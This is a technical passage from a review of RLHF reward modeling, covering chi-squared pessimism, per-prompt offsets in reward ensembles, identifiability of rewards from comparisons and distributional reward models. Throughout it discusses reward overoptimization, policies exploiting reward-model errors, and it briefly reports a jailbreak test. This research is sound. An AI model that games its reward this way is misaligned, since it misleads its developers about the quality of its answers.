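$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r-r\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy moves.

Suppose the reward model is exact except for one response in a million, which it overrates by 10. Then $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01, but a policy that writes this response half the time has an average error of 5. The policy's KL divergence is only about 6, because KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Best-of-1,000 sampling has roughly the same KL. The policy's chi-squared divergence is about 250,000, and the inequality gives the correct error of 5.

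The two penalties also lead to different policies. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\nu}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward is no longer in an exponent. If a rare response is overrated by one unit, the others score zero and $\beta=0.1$, its probability rises about 11-fold. Under the KL penalty it rises 22,000-fold.

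Huang and colleagues' algorithm, $\chi^2$-preference optimization, combines the $\chi^2$ and KL divergences by changing one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. The main argument for the algorithm is their proof that the data need to cover only the policy used for comparison, the same standard that pessimistic methods meet in offline reinforcement learning.

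*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) extends the idea to sampling without training. Best-of-$n$ can make a response up to $n$ times more likely, so the bound on its error grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, and drawing more responses can make the result worse. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws many responses but accepts each with a probability based on the chi-squared formula above. Extra draws bring the output's distribution closer to a fixed target instead of pushing it further towards the highest score. The paper includes a proof that this method is optimal when nothing is known about the starting policy except its coverage, and that best-of-$n$ in general is not.

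This seems to conflict with the measurements of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. On a safety task and a summarization task, they found that best-of-$n$ came close to the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. But they measured how efficiently each method increases a given reward, and a method can increase a learned reward very efficiently while still exploiting its errors.

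### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Another option is to build pessimism into the reward model and leave policy training unchanged. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) introduces pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which starts from an ordinary reward model and alternates between two steps. First, a sampler draws several responses and keeps those that the current reward model scores highest. Then a gradient step on the reward model lowers the advantage of those responses over a reference, while a loss on the comparisons keeps the model consistent with the annotators' choices. If a high score has little support in the data, lowering it adds little to the comparison loss, so the score falls.

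The final stage trains a policy on the resulting reward. In principle, this stage needs no KL penalty because the reward model is already pessimistic. In experiments on Reddit summaries, PPO learned a good policy without the penalty, even though the policy moved far from the training data.

However, fine-tuning lowers only the scores of responses that the sampler finds. A sampler that draws 64 responses per prompt will rarely find one that the starting policy writes once in a million attempts. PPO can still raise the probability of that response gradually over thousands of updates, and nothing guarantees that the response's score is pessimistic.

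### What the guarantees assume

All of these proofs need the set of candidate reward functions to contain the true reward, or something very close to it. Suppose the candidates are linear in length, the annotators compared summaries of 20 to 60 words, and the data imply that each extra word adds between 0.04 and 0.06 to the reward. Every function in the confidence set then gives a higher reward to a 500-word summary than to a 60-word one, so the pessimistic policy writes very long summaries, just as it would with an ensemble. A more flexible class would include functions that fall after 60 words, whether or not there is a good reason for the fall, so the worst case would be severe for almost any unfamiliar response. The choice of class thus determines how the method extrapolates, and the comparisons can't show which class is right.

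Even a correct class of reward functions only helps recover the reward behind the annotators' choices, so if their labels are biased, more data will shrink the confidence set around a biased reward.

The linear theory also assumes fixed features. In practice, training a reward model changes the whole network, so the features depend on the same comparisons used to measure uncertainty about their weights. Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. They extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the new bound has an error term that depends on how curved the reward function is and doesn't vanish with more data.

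Finally, developers have to tune the radius, because its theoretical value contains unknown constants and is usually far too large. The result can depend heavily on their choice. In the earlier example, a radius below 0.075 selects the joke, one between 0.075 and 0.5 selects the worked example, and one above 0.5 keeps the reference answer. Liu and colleagues tuned the corresponding weight to 0.005. Zhang and colleagues tried four values for the squared radius, from 1 to 15, and looked for one that kept uncertainty stable and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. In their experiments with human preferences, that reward came from the same model whose errors the radius was supposed to cover.

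## What comparisons leave undetermined in a reward model

Ensemble disagreement works as a warning for dynamics models partly because all the members predict in the same units. Reward models have no such shared units, because comparisons leave the zero point of their scores arbitrary and often determine the scale poorly. Two reward models can therefore give very different numbers even if they agree on everything the comparisons could reveal.

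### A free constant for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$, so adding any constant $C(x)$ to all of a prompt's scores leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt, say +5 for a question about tax law and −40 for a request for a poem.

With a single reward model, this does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues show that reward models that differ only by such constants lead to the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the exact solution, the constant multiplies both every response's weight and the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. Best-of-$n$ sampling is also unaffected, because it only ranks responses to the same prompt. Large constants can make policy-gradient training noisier, so developers often normalize rewards to average zero.

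Training on comparisons doesn't push the reward offset on a given prompt towards any particular value. For example, a constant term in the network's last layer has no effect on the loss, so it keeps its initial value. The offset depends on the random starting weights and on how the network generalizes.

### What the constant does to an ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has two members, and member B's scores for one prompt are all shifted down by 3:

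| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Member B | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| Member B without the shift | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of A and B | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 |
| Variance without the shift | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Member A ranks Response 1 higher by one point and member B ranks Response 2 higher by one point, so the fair result is a tie. But B's score is the minimum for both responses, so worst-case optimization uses only B's scores and selects Response 2. Uncertainty-weighted optimization with $\lambda=0.5$ gives Response 1 a score of −3.5 and Response 2 a score of −2.0, so it also selects Response 2. If B's scores had been shifted up by 3 instead, both rules would have selected Response 1.

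To see where the problem comes from, write member $j$'s score as $s_j(y)+c_j$, where $c_j$ is its offset on this prompt. The variance across members is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(s(y)+c)=\operatorname{Var}(s(y))+\operatorname{Var}(c)+2\operatorname{Cov}(s(y),c)$$

The variance of the offsets is 2.25 for both responses, so it doesn't affect the choice. The covariance term adds 1.5 for Response 1 and subtracts 1.5 for Response 2, so it does affect the choice. Penalizing this term has the same effect as giving each member a weight of $1-2\lambda(c_j-\bar c)$ in the average, where $\bar c$ is the mean offset. In the example, A's weight is −0.5 and B's is 2.5, so a higher score from A lowers a response's weighted average.

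The plain mean doesn't have this problem, because the average of the members' constants is another constant. Comparing the mean with a pessimistic rule without correcting for offsets therefore puts the pessimistic rule at a disadvantage.

Offsets can also make members appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose both members score Response 1 one point higher than Response 2, which implies a 73% chance that Response 1 wins, but one member's scores are all 3 points lower than the other's. *RewardUQ* uses the standard deviation across members to build an interval around each response's score, then uses the ends of these intervals to bound the chance of winning. With its usual width of two standard deviations, the lower bound in this example would be below 0.1% and the upper bound above 99.9%.

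### Ways to remove the constant

Eisenstein and colleagues add a centering term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are again the chosen and rejected responses, and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The term is zero when a pair's two scores are opposites, such as 0.5 and −0.5. It removes the arbitrary shift without changing the difference between the scores.

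*RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Yet when the paper tuned ensembles of 20 small heads, the best setting for three of the ten base models had no centering. It judged the settings by accuracy and calibration on comparisons and didn't train any policies, so this result doesn't show how much centering helps during optimization.

The centering term acts only on the training pairs, so offsets can reappear on new prompts. It also treats every pair as having the same average quality. Suppose four responses to a prompt are worth 3, 2, −2 and −3, and annotators compare the two good ones with each other and the two bad ones with each other. Centering pulls the scores towards 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which ranks the response worth −2 above the one worth 2. Training on other prompts may prevent this, but if it doesn't, the ensemble members will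 tend to make the same mistake and so show little disagreement.

Another remedy is to sample several responses to each prompt and subtract each member's average score for that prompt from its scores. This removes the constant exactly if the subtraction comes before combining the members' scores. GRPO's usual normalization comes too late because it subtracts the group's average from the combined reward, which the offsets have already distorted. Subtracting each member's average over the whole dataset doesn't work either, because a member that is 3 points too low on one prompt and 3 points too high on the next has an average offset of zero.

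Subtracting a group average can also remove real disagreement. If every sampled response is a list and the members disagree about the value of lists, that disagreement is part of each member's average, so subtracting the average removes it.

The third option is to measure the variance of score differences from a reference response $y_0$:

$$u^2(x,y)=\operatorname{Var}_j\big[r_j(x,y)-r_j(x,y_0)\big]$$

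Subtracting the reference response's reward cancels the constant for every prompt, including new ones. The penalty then reflects uncertainty about how much better a response is than the reference, and comparisons can reduce that uncertainty. Confidence-set methods subtract a reference for the same reason.

The same approach works for a Bayesian linear head. In the earlier two-feature example, the comparisons measured the first feature well and the second not at all. The reward of a response with one unit of each has an uncertainty of about 1.0. If the reference response has the same amount of the second feature and none of the first, the uncertainty of the difference in reward is only 0.1.

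However, the result depends on which response is the reference. In the two-member example, if Response 2 is the reference, the variance is 1 for Response 1 and 0 for Response 2. If Response 1 is the reference, the values swap. The reference never receives a penalty, so it ranks first in any tie. Averaging over several responses from the starting policy would make the choice less arbitrary.

### Margins that can grow without limit

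The Bradley–Terry model gives the scale of the scores a meaning. If annotators choose one response 99 times out of 100, the best-fitting difference in reward, $\Delta$, is 4.6. But if they choose it every time, no finite difference fits best, because the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, from 0.0067 at $\Delta = 5$ to 0.000045 at $\Delta = 10$.

When a pair has only one label, one side has won every comparison, so a larger margin for that side always lowers the pair's loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a pair's influence on training is proportional to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident. This slows the margin's growth but doesn't stop it. Unless conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the margin, its size partly reflects how long the developers trained the network.

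This affects ensembles even after the offsets are removed. Suppose two members give the winning response leads of 5 and 10 points over the losing one. The mean lead is 7.5 and the variance is 6.25, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the penalized lead is about 4.4. Doubling all the scores lowers it to 2.5, and doubling again lowers it to −20. All three versions fit the comparison almost perfectly, but the last one ranks the losing response first.

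### Groups of responses that nobody compared

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a more serious gap in the data. Suppose a developer collects some answers that reason step by step and others that answer directly, and annotators compare answers only within each group. Adding a constant $M$ to every score in the first group and subtracting $M$ from every score in the second leaves the loss unchanged. A reward model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss with an error of any size. The same can happen if annotators never compare helpful answers with refusals, or answers that use a search tool with answers that don't.

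This error changes the policy, unlike a constant added to the reward of every answer to the prompt. It multiplies the odds of an answer from the first group by $e^{2M/\beta}$, which is about 500 million for $M=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The uncertainty is epistemic, and an ensemble should show it as disagreement between members. The centering term reduces that disagreement by pulling the rewards of both groups towards zero in every member.

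Ford showed in 1957 that comparisons determine the scores of a fixed set of competitors exactly when, however the competitors are split into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. A prompt with two responses and one label can't meet this condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classical theory doesn't apply directly to reward models, because a single network has to score every response to every prompt. The network relies on what it has learned from other prompts to determine what the label leaves open, so the size of the margin between two responses depends heavily on how the network generalizes.

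### What unlimited comparisons would determine

More data would solve some of these problems. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which would remain even with infinite data. They group together reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity within a group is harmless for a given purpose if every function in it leads to the same result. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt is therefore harmless for finding the best policy under a KL penalty, but it can change an ensemble's variance.

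Their results cover tasks with many steps, where annotators compare whole sequences of actions. If the annotators' errors follow the logistic rule, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every possible sequence up to one shared constant. This assumes annotators also compare sequences with different starting points. In RLHF the starting point is the prompt, and annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant.

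Annotators who make mistakes of this kind provide more information than annotators who never do. Suppose three responses are worth 0, 1 and 10. An annotator who always picks the better one would make the same choices if the third were worth 1.5. A noisy annotator would prefer the third response to the second 99.99% of the time if the third were worth 10, but 62% of the time if it were worth 1.5. This difference matters for training because a policy that writes the worst and best responses equally often averages 5 in the first case, which is much better than always writing the middle one, and 0.75 in the second, which is slightly worse.

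These results also assume that the rule for annotators' errors is correct. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developers sampled. For example, suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, comparisons of A with B and B with C imply that A's reward is two points higher than C's, but direct comparisons of A with C imply a difference of only one point. More labels of either kind won't resolve the conflict.

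### Feedback that would fix the scores

The most direct solution is to have annotators rate each response on its own. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such pointwise labels can be combined without adjustment. Ratings also help with ranking, since *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that smaller errors in individual scores lower the bound on how often a model misorders pairs. But annotators must apply the same standard across thousands of prompts. A strict annotator's 6 may be a generous annotator's 8, which brings back an offset for each annotator.

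Pointwise labels don't prevent ensemble members from sharing errors either. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for news summaries on such labels, but ensembles improved the results only slightly, probably because every member gave high scores to very short summaries.

Annotators could also say how much better the preferred response is. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes the standard loss for treating all pairs alike, regardless of how much the responses differ in quality. If "slightly better" means a reward difference of 1 and "much better" a difference of 3, each margin has a finite target. However, annotators would have to answer a harder question, and developers would have to choose the numbers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend collecting this kind of information, but it wouldn't be enough in their example, because shifting the rewards of a whole group of answers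 by the same amount leaves the differences within the group unchanged. Annotators would still have to compare answers from different groups or rate answers individually.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer and give 1 point for a passed test or a correct final result and 0 for a failure. The same scoring applies to every prompt, so both the zero point and the scale are fixed. However, someone has to write the tests, and they don't measure qualities such as clarity or tact.

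Skalse and colleagues prove that combining types of feedback can help if each type resolves something the other leaves open. Developers can also learn more from ordinary comparisons by collecting several labels per pair and including pairs that connect different kinds of responses, though both options use labels that could have covered new prompts.

### How to measure the effect in practice

Researchers could measure the offsets in existing ensembles without new training. They would score several responses to each prompt, then split the variance between members into a part that all the responses share and a remainder. In the two-member example, the average variance is 2.5, of which 2.25 comes from the offset. If the shared part is usually small in real ensembles, the correction will make little difference.

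If it is large, the next step would be to train policies with the same ensemble and KL penalty, once with the raw penalty and once with the variance of score differences, and have people judge the results. A third run could rescale the members to the same average margin on held-out pairs, to test the effect of scale. Offsets probably don't fully explain pessimism's weak results, because it rarely beat the plain mean in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments even with the centering term. A clear improvement in ensembles trained without centering would mean that earlier comparisons had underestimated pessimism. Otherwise, shared errors would more likely explain its weak results.

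## Whether preference labels can separate noise from ignorance

In robotics, penalizing uncertainty or exploring to reduce it makes sense only when the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing data. A policy that maximizes average return already accounts for a robot's random sliding on gravel. But if the robot has never driven on ice, it has no data to correct a wrong prediction about ice, and driving there would improve the prediction.

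Reward models also need to distinguish noise from ignorance. A predicted preference of 50% between two poems may mean that readers are evenly split, in which case a policy that writes either poem isn't exploiting an error. It may also mean that the training data contained no poetry, so the scores for both poems could be badly wrong.

### Splitting the entropy of a label

For dynamics models, the usual split uses variances. For a label with two possible values, researchers often use entropy instead. If one response wins with probability $p$, the label's entropy in bits is

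$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. For an ensemble whose members predict $p_1,\dots,p_E$, with average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1E\sum_e h(p_e)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{h(\bar p)-\frac1E\sum_e h(p_e)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much the label would reveal about which member is right. Two ensembles that both predict 50% on average can differ completely:

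| | Every member predicts 0.5 | Half predict 0.9, half predict 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Noise | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Ignorance | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Another label would help the second ensemble but would be almost useless for the first. Arbitrary offsets also don't affect the split, because each member's probability depends only on the difference between its two scores.

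The formula can still fail when predictions are near 50% or near 100%. If regularization keeps every member's scores near zero on unfamiliar text, all members predict about 50%, and the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as noise even though no member has relevant data. If two members instead give the winner leads of 5 and 10 points, they predict 99.3% and 99.995%. The ignorance about the label is then only about 0.003 bits, but the variance of the reward difference is 6.25. Policy optimization uses the reward, so a disagreement that barely affects the label's entropy can still matter.

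### Two models of the same choices

A dynamics model can learn the noise level directly. If the same push moves a robot to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 meters on three occasions, the average estimates the mean and the spread estimates the noise. Labels for one pair of responses are only zeros and ones, so their mean determines their variance. If a fraction $p = 0.73$ of annotators prefer one response, the variance is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.2, whatever caused the split. A thousand more labels would measure $p$ more precisely, but they wouldn't provide a separate estimate of the noise.

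This leaves room for two statistical models, which *RewardUQ* compares in an appendix. In the standard one, each response has a fixed reward, and all the randomness comes from the annotator's choice. Any uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic. In the other, the reward itself is random:

$$R\sim\mathcal N\big(r(x,y),\,s^2(x,y)\big),\qquad P(y_1\succ y_2\mid R_1,R_2)=\sigma(R_1-R_2)$$

Averaging over the random rewards flattens the logistic curve. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the mean rewards and $v$ is the variance of the reward difference, a common approximation is

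$$P(y_1\succ y_2)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

A variance of about 7.6 makes the denominator 2, so the model with random rewards predicts nearly the same choices as a model with fixed rewards and half the margins:

| Random reward, $v=7.6$ | Share preferring the better response | Fixed reward | Share preferring the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 2 | 72.9% | Margin 1 | 73.1% |
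| Margin 4 | 88.8% | Margin 2 | 88.1% |
| Margin 8 | 99.2% | Margin 4 | 98.2% |

Telling 88.8% from 88.1% would take roughly 8,000 labels for a single pair. Even then, a slightly different margin would remove the discrepancy.

This matters mainly when noise varies between prompts. If the noise were the same for every prompt, it would only rescale the rewards, and doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient, which developers tune anyway. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a model in which each prompt has its own noise scale $q$, and the chance of a choice is $\sigma\big((r_1-r_2)/q\big)$. Comparisons determine only the ratio of the reward gap to $q$. A gap of 4 between two answers to a difficult medical question, with a noise scale of 4, produces the same labels as a gap of 1 between two layouts of a shopping list,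 with a noise scale of 1. A standard reward model would give both pairs a margin of 1, so policy training would penalize a serious medical mistake no more than a clumsy layout.

### Data that could tell them apart

Repeated labels on the same pair from identified annotators would help most. Suppose 50 of 100 people choose poem A over poem B. If the same 50 choose A again a week later, the split reflects stable tastes. If half of the people who chose each poem switch, each person's choice is close to a coin flip. Most preference datasets can't be used for this test because they have one label per pair and don't record who gave it.

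Comparisons that share items provide further clues. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 70% of the time. If choices depended only on the gap in quality, A and C would have the largest gap, so annotators should prefer A to C at least 90% of the time. The lower figure suggests that A and C are hard to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) develops tests of this sort that allow for differences between people. Conventional versions require each person's exact choice probabilities for every pair, and nobody has that data.

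Counting unknowns gives a rough idea of the data required. Suppose each of $n$ responses to a prompt has its own mean reward and its own independent Gaussian noise. Fixing the arbitrary zero point and scale leaves $2n-2$ unknowns, and each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs gives one preference probability. Two responses give only one probability for two unknowns, but five give ten for eight, so many labels on every pair could in principle reveal which responses have noisier rewards.

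Pairwise preferences don't reveal how noisy each reward is if the noise in different responses is correlated, for example because annotators who like one long answer tend to like another. Two rewards with a variance of 1 each and no correlation have a difference with variance 2, and so do two rewards with a variance of 2 each and a correlation of 0.5. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't reveal such correlations in a Gaussian model, and recommends asking people to pick the best of three.

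Some errors in labels don't average out. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who pay limited attention and otherwise fall back on a default. Suppose 73% choose the longer of two answers, which corresponds to a logit of 1. The longer answer might be better by 1, with annotators reading both carefully. Or it might be worse by 1, with annotators giving that difference half its weight and a habit of choosing long answers adding 1.5. Both explanations predict the same labels. The paper proves that a larger network, a Bayesian prior or more labels of the same kind can't separate reward from attention and defaults without further assumptions.

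Other measurements could supply the missing information. People tend to decide faster when the difference between two options is larger, and *Time will tell* (2018) derives a condition under which response times reveal preferences without any assumption about the noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation of a Gaussian reward, so it also asks annotators whether each response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgments place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its reward must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% placed it above 0 instead, with the same 50% above 1, the standard deviation would be 2.

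### Reward distributions learned from ratings

Numerical ratings offer a more familiar solution, because a reward model can be trained to predict a rating just as a dynamics model is trained to predict a robot's recorded next state. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built URM, a network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. They trained it on HelpSteer2, which has numerical scores for each attribute, using the same Gaussian likelihood as a probabilistic dynamics model.

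The predicted variance depends on the choice of loss. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a score from the predicted Gaussian and minimizing its squared distance from the rating $R$. The expected loss is $(\mu-R)^2+\sigma^2$, which is always lower with a smaller $\sigma$, so the predicted standard deviations shrank to around 0.01. This version still ranked responses better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, scoring 89.9 compared with 87.6 for the version trained by likelihood. Accurate ranking is therefore no evidence that a predicted variance measures uncertainty.

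To measure ignorance, the team trained three URMs with different random seeds and took the largest gap between their rewards. They then tested unfamiliar inputs, arithmetic problems with random numbers such as 21343 × 39414. The gap rose as expected, but the variance predicted by a single URM rose too. That variance is supposed to measure disagreement among raters. A multiplication has one right answer, and the sample responses in the paper are all correct, so raters should have little to disagree about. URM's variance therefore appears to reflect ignorance as well as noise on inputs unlike its training data.

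The uncertainty signal was still useful. With PPO and no penalty on uncertain responses, the trained policy won 60.2% of comparisons with its starting policy, and penalizing responses above an uncertainty threshold raised that rate. This supports filtering out doubtful scores, but it doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the filter removed.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) drops the Gaussian assumption. For each of 19 attributes, linear layers on a fixed language model predict 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The loss for the quantile at level $\tau$ multiplies the absolute error by $\tau$ when the rating lies above the prediction and by $1-\tau$ when it lies below. At the 5th percentile, predicting too high therefore adds 19 times as much loss as predicting too low by the same amount, which pushes the prediction down until about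 5% of ratings fall below it. A second network, trained on comparisons, weights the attributes for each prompt. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, slightly above the 90.8 of a similar model that predicts single values.

Quantiles can represent a response that half of the raters love and half hate, which a single Gaussian can't. However, the model combines attributes by adding their quantiles, which is exact only if the attributes rise and fall together. If some raters find an answer helpful but unsafe and others find it unhelpful but safe, the combined range will be too wide. The limitations of the linear layers can also show up as noise. If the layers can't distinguish two responses with different ratings, the difference appears as spread in the predictions for both.

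### Reward distributions learned from comparisons

Ratings are less common than comparisons, so Sun, Cheng and colleagues (*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, 2025) tried to learn a distribution of rewards from comparisons alone. Their model, PURM, also outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Training maximizes the probability of the annotators' choices under the model with random rewards.

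The shape of the logistic curve lets preference labels train the variance, because noise pulls the predicted probability toward 50%. If PURM places the chosen response 2 points ahead, adding noise with a variance of 7.6 lowers the predicted probability of the choice from 88% to 73%. If it places the chosen response 2 points behind, the same noise raises the probability from 12% to 27% and lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.31. Training therefore reduces the variance for pairs that PURM ranks correctly and increases it for pairs that it ranks wrongly.

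This gives the variance a direction to move in, but the data still don't determine its final value. For a pair with a 73% preference, infinitely many combinations of margin and variance fit equally well. Which one PURM learns depends on the starting weights, the length of training and what the network has learned from other pairs.

Sun and colleagues don't use the standard deviation directly as a penalty. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient

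$$BC=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\;e^{-\Delta^2/4v}$$

Here $\Delta$ is again the difference between the two mean rewards, and $v=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$ is the variance of the reward difference. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. A response's uncertainty is its average coefficient with many other responses.

This is a flawed safeguard against overoptimization because a greatly overrated response would receive almost no penalty. Suppose all standard deviations are 1 and the other responses have a mean reward of 0. A response with a mean of 2 then has an uncertainty of 0.61, while one with a mean of 6 has an uncertainty of only 0.01. The average also includes responses to other prompts, so it depends on the arbitrary offset of each prompt's scores.

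PURM still did well in its tests. Sun and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a growing share of the training pairs. PURM's measured uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, because labels that are nearly all reversed are consistent with each other. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models didn't show this pattern. PURM was also less certain about mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than about ordinary chat, while the ensemble's disagreement was similar for all of them.

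The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and compared its responses with GPT-4o's, using a smaller OpenAI model as the judge. The best win rate during training was 54.7% with PURM, 50.3% with the lowest score of the five-model ensemble and 49.1% with a single reward model. Penalizing the overlap also worked better than penalizing the standard deviation. These results show that penalizing the overlap delayed overoptimization in one setup, but not that PURM separated noise from ignorance, since the overlap depends on the means as well as the variances.

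### Disagreement between people

Much of what these models treat as noise is disagreement between people with different tastes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Not counting slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers classified samples of these disagreements by hand and found that more than three quarters involved matters such as length, technical depth or an ambiguous prompt. Outright errors in a response contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

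Standard reward models predicted clear winners for contested pairs, much as they did for pairs on which everyone agreed, even when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained them on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. Models that predicted a distribution were better at recognizing contested pairs. Their chance of rating a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one was 0.16 higher.

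*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains how a single score handles such disagreement. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income, mood or instructions. If developers compare all pairs of responses equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each one wins. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit.

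Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 units of benefit from a paragraph about the grant and 20% gain 5. The average benefit is 0.92, but an answer with the paragraph loses 80% of its comparisons with one that leaves it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a choice shows which answer a student prefers but not how much the difference matters to that student.

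Distributional preference learning (DPL) tries at least to detect the problem. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response and minimizes

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and response 1 is the chosen one. Another version predicts probabilities for a fixed set of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues state explicitly that DPL doesn't model uncertainty from limited data. Even with infinite data, its distributions would stay wide wherever people disagree.

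Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves this loss unchanged. A penalty on the variance would grow a hundredfold while the means grew tenfold, so the ranking could change. A low quantile, such as the 1st percentile, $\mu-2.33\sigma$, is multiplied by ten along with the means, so its ranking stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 1st percentile in their main experiment.

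Reward models were trained on a dataset in which half of the labels reward helpfulness and the other half reward harmlessness, without being told which was which. DPL could explain 0.53 of the variation in reward from the text, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone. DPL had therefore detected that the combined labels followed conflicting standards.

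The researchers also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Using the 1st percentile of DPL's predictions lowered this to 20% for the Gaussian version and 13% for the version with fixed scores. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. Without the low percentile, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from penalizing disagreement. The researchers didn't train policies on these rewards.

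### Annotators who differ in reliability

Recent statistical work uses information about the annotators directly. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares the same reward function but applies it with different consistency:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,a)=\sigma\big(c(a)\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

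Here $a$ describes the annotator, and $c(a)$ is larger for people who choose more consistently. Doubling $c$ and halving $r$ would leave the choices unchanged, so the researchers fix the coefficient of one annotator characteristic at 1 to set the scale.

They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons derived from the scores of 1,500 people in 75 countries. The estimated consistency was higher for people somewhat familiar with language models and lower for those unsure whether they had used one. But the model assumes that annotators differ only in reliability, so someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that prefers long ones would count as unreliable, or as adversarial if $c(a)$ is negative. The findings of Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that such differences in taste are common.

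The method also gives confidence intervals for rewards and widens them to account for uncertainty about the annotators' consistency. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. The calculation adds the variances of the two estimates as if their errors were independent. But both estimates use the same estimated weights, so errors in the weights of features that the responses share should cancel. The intervals for differences can therefore be much too wide when the responses are similar.

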